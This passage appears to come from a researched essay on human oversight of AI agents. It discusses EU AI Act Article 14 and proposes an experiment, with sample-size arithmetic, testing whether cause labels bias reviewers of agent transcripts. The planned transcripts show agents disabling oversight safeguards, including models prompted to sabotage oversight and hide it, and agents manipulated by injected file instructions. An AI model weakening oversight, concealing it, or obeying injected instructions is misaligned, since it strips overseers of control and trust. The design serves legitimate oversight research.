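Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of it. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

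This gives a reviewer of anomalies limited help. Awareness has the weakest record of the remedies in the trials, and the two-person rule does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. The article also applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent may not be one. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A developer could use the time to find out which forms of oversight work.

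### A trial of labels

Before designing procedures to guard against labels, researchers should test whether labels mislead people who review AI transcripts. Sunde and Dror's study of digital forensic examiners is a useful model. The examiners had four to five hours to analyse a three-gigabyte file about a leak of confidential information, according to The Justice Gap. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* mentions versions of the case background in which the suspect had confessed or the police thought someone had framed her.

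An AI trial could go further and score each conclusion as right or wrong, because researchers can create the cause. Participants would be engineers and security analysts who already read agents' logs. Each would review twelve transcripts in which an agent disables or deletes something that protects human oversight. In four, the researchers have planted a software fault. In another four, an outsider's instruction in a file has manipulated the agent. In the last four, the researchers have trained or prompted the model to weaken oversight and hide that it is doing so, and they remove any such prompt from the reviewer's copy.

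A planted cause may not have produced the behaviour. A model with a secret order to sabotage might delete a module because it looked like dead code. The researchers should therefore rerun each case without the planted cause and keep the transcript only if the behaviour then mostly disappears.

Each transcript arrives with the tag "bug", "jailbreak" or "deception", or with no tag. Three causes and four tagging conditions make twelve combinations. Every reviewer sees each combination once, so each reviewer gets three transcripts with no tag, three with the right tag and six with a wrong one. The researchers rotate the tags between reviewers so every transcript appears equally often in each condition and an unusually hard one can't distort the comparison.

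The reviewers give a cause, a probability for each alternative and, if they wish, the answer "undetermined". The researchers measure five things:

- accuracy, counting "undetermined" as not correct but also reporting it separately
- false accusations, where a reviewer names deception in a case of a fault or a manipulated prompt
- missed deception, where a reviewer attributes a deceptive case to something else
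- confidence in right and wrong answers
- reading time, with a record of which passages the reviewer opened

The test needs to measure both missed deceptions and false accusations, because a "deception" tag could simply make reviewers quicker to accuse. They would then catch more deceptive agents but also wrongly accuse more innocent ones, and overall accuracy might hardly change. The reviewers' probability estimates help distinguish this shift from a real loss of ability to tell deceptive agents from innocent ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* recommends a similar use of confidence ratings in tests of firearms examiners.

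That article also describes problems with the firearms test mentioned above. On one question, 98% of examiners answered correctly, so that question was almost useless for comparing their skill. Some participants assumed that there had to be a match. The quality of the markings also varied between participants' bullets, even though the same guns had fired them. The AI trial should therefore test the transcripts on a few reviewers first, give everyone identical copies, and include some extra cases with a fourth cause so that reviewers can't assume one of the three tags must be right.

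Collins's objection to research on anchoring applies here too. Reviewers who think the tags come from a good monitor have reason to follow them. One answer is to tell half of the reviewers, truthfully, that the researchers assigned the tags at random. A tag then carries no information, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error under Bayes' rule. The other half would see the tags as they might appear at work, from a monitor of unstated accuracy, and learn afterwards that the tags were random.

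### How many judgments the trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual approximate formula for the number of independent judgments in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected proportions of correct verdicts. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and z₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

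The figures from Berlin, 0.49 without a list and 0.75 with a list that contained the answer, give

n = 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.1875) / 0.0676 ≈ 51

A rise from 0.49 to 0.59 would still be useful to a developer but is much harder to detect:

n = 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.2419) / 0.01 ≈ 386

The formula also works for a fall, such as the harm from a wrong tag. A small study can rule out only large effects. If Sunde and Dror had scored their 53 examiners as right or wrong in four equal groups, they could have reliably detected a rise from 0.49 only if it reached about 0.93.

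With 129 reviewers, the AI trial would produce 387 judgments without a tag, 387 with the right tag and 774 with a wrong one. At half an hour per transcript, these would take about 774 hours of skilled work, not counting the extra cases. Splitting the reviewers by what they know about the tags would leave too few in each half to detect a ten-point effect, so getting a separate answer for each half would require twice as many reviewers.

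The trial has fewer judgments for measuring each error type, because only a third of the transcripts involve deception. With 129 untagged and 129 correctly tagged judgments of deceptive cases, it could reliably detect a change of about 17 points in missed deception, but not a change of 10.

Also, n counts independent verdicts, but twelve verdicts from one reviewer resemble one another more than verdicts from twelve people. If each reviewer saw only one kind of tag, and the correlation between verdicts from the same person were 0.1, the researchers would have to multiply 386 by 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, which gives about 811 judgments and 68 reviewers per group. Giving every reviewer all the tags avoids most of this problem, since each person serves as their own comparison. Twelve transcripts would still not represent all anomalies, so it would be better to prepare several dozen and give each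 reviewer a different twelve.

The same formula can estimate how many times to rerun a model. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 70% from one of 10% takes fewer than ten runs of each version, though the approximation is rough with so few. Distinguishing 13% from 5% takes about 200 runs of each. The reviewer of the deleted module could therefore learn a lot from twenty runs, but that would have been far too few for Kimi's workaround, which appeared in 13% of runs.

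A developer could use the result to decide whether its monitor should show a suspected cause. If showing a correct cause raises reviewers' accuracy by g points and showing a wrong one lowers it by l points, showing the suspected cause improves average accuracy only when the monitor is right more than l / (g + l) of the time. If g is 10 and l is 20, the monitor would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. A developer that considers missed deception worse than a false accusation should weight the two errors accordingly instead of using plain accuracy.

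If wrong tags do cause harm, a second trial could test the procedures. All reviewers would receive wrongly tagged transcripts, and a randomly chosen half would either use the list of causes or see the tag only after making a first assessment. Detecting a ten-point improvement would again take about 386 independent judgments in each group. Another group would need to follow the same procedures with correct tags, to measure how many correct verdicts the procedures prevent.
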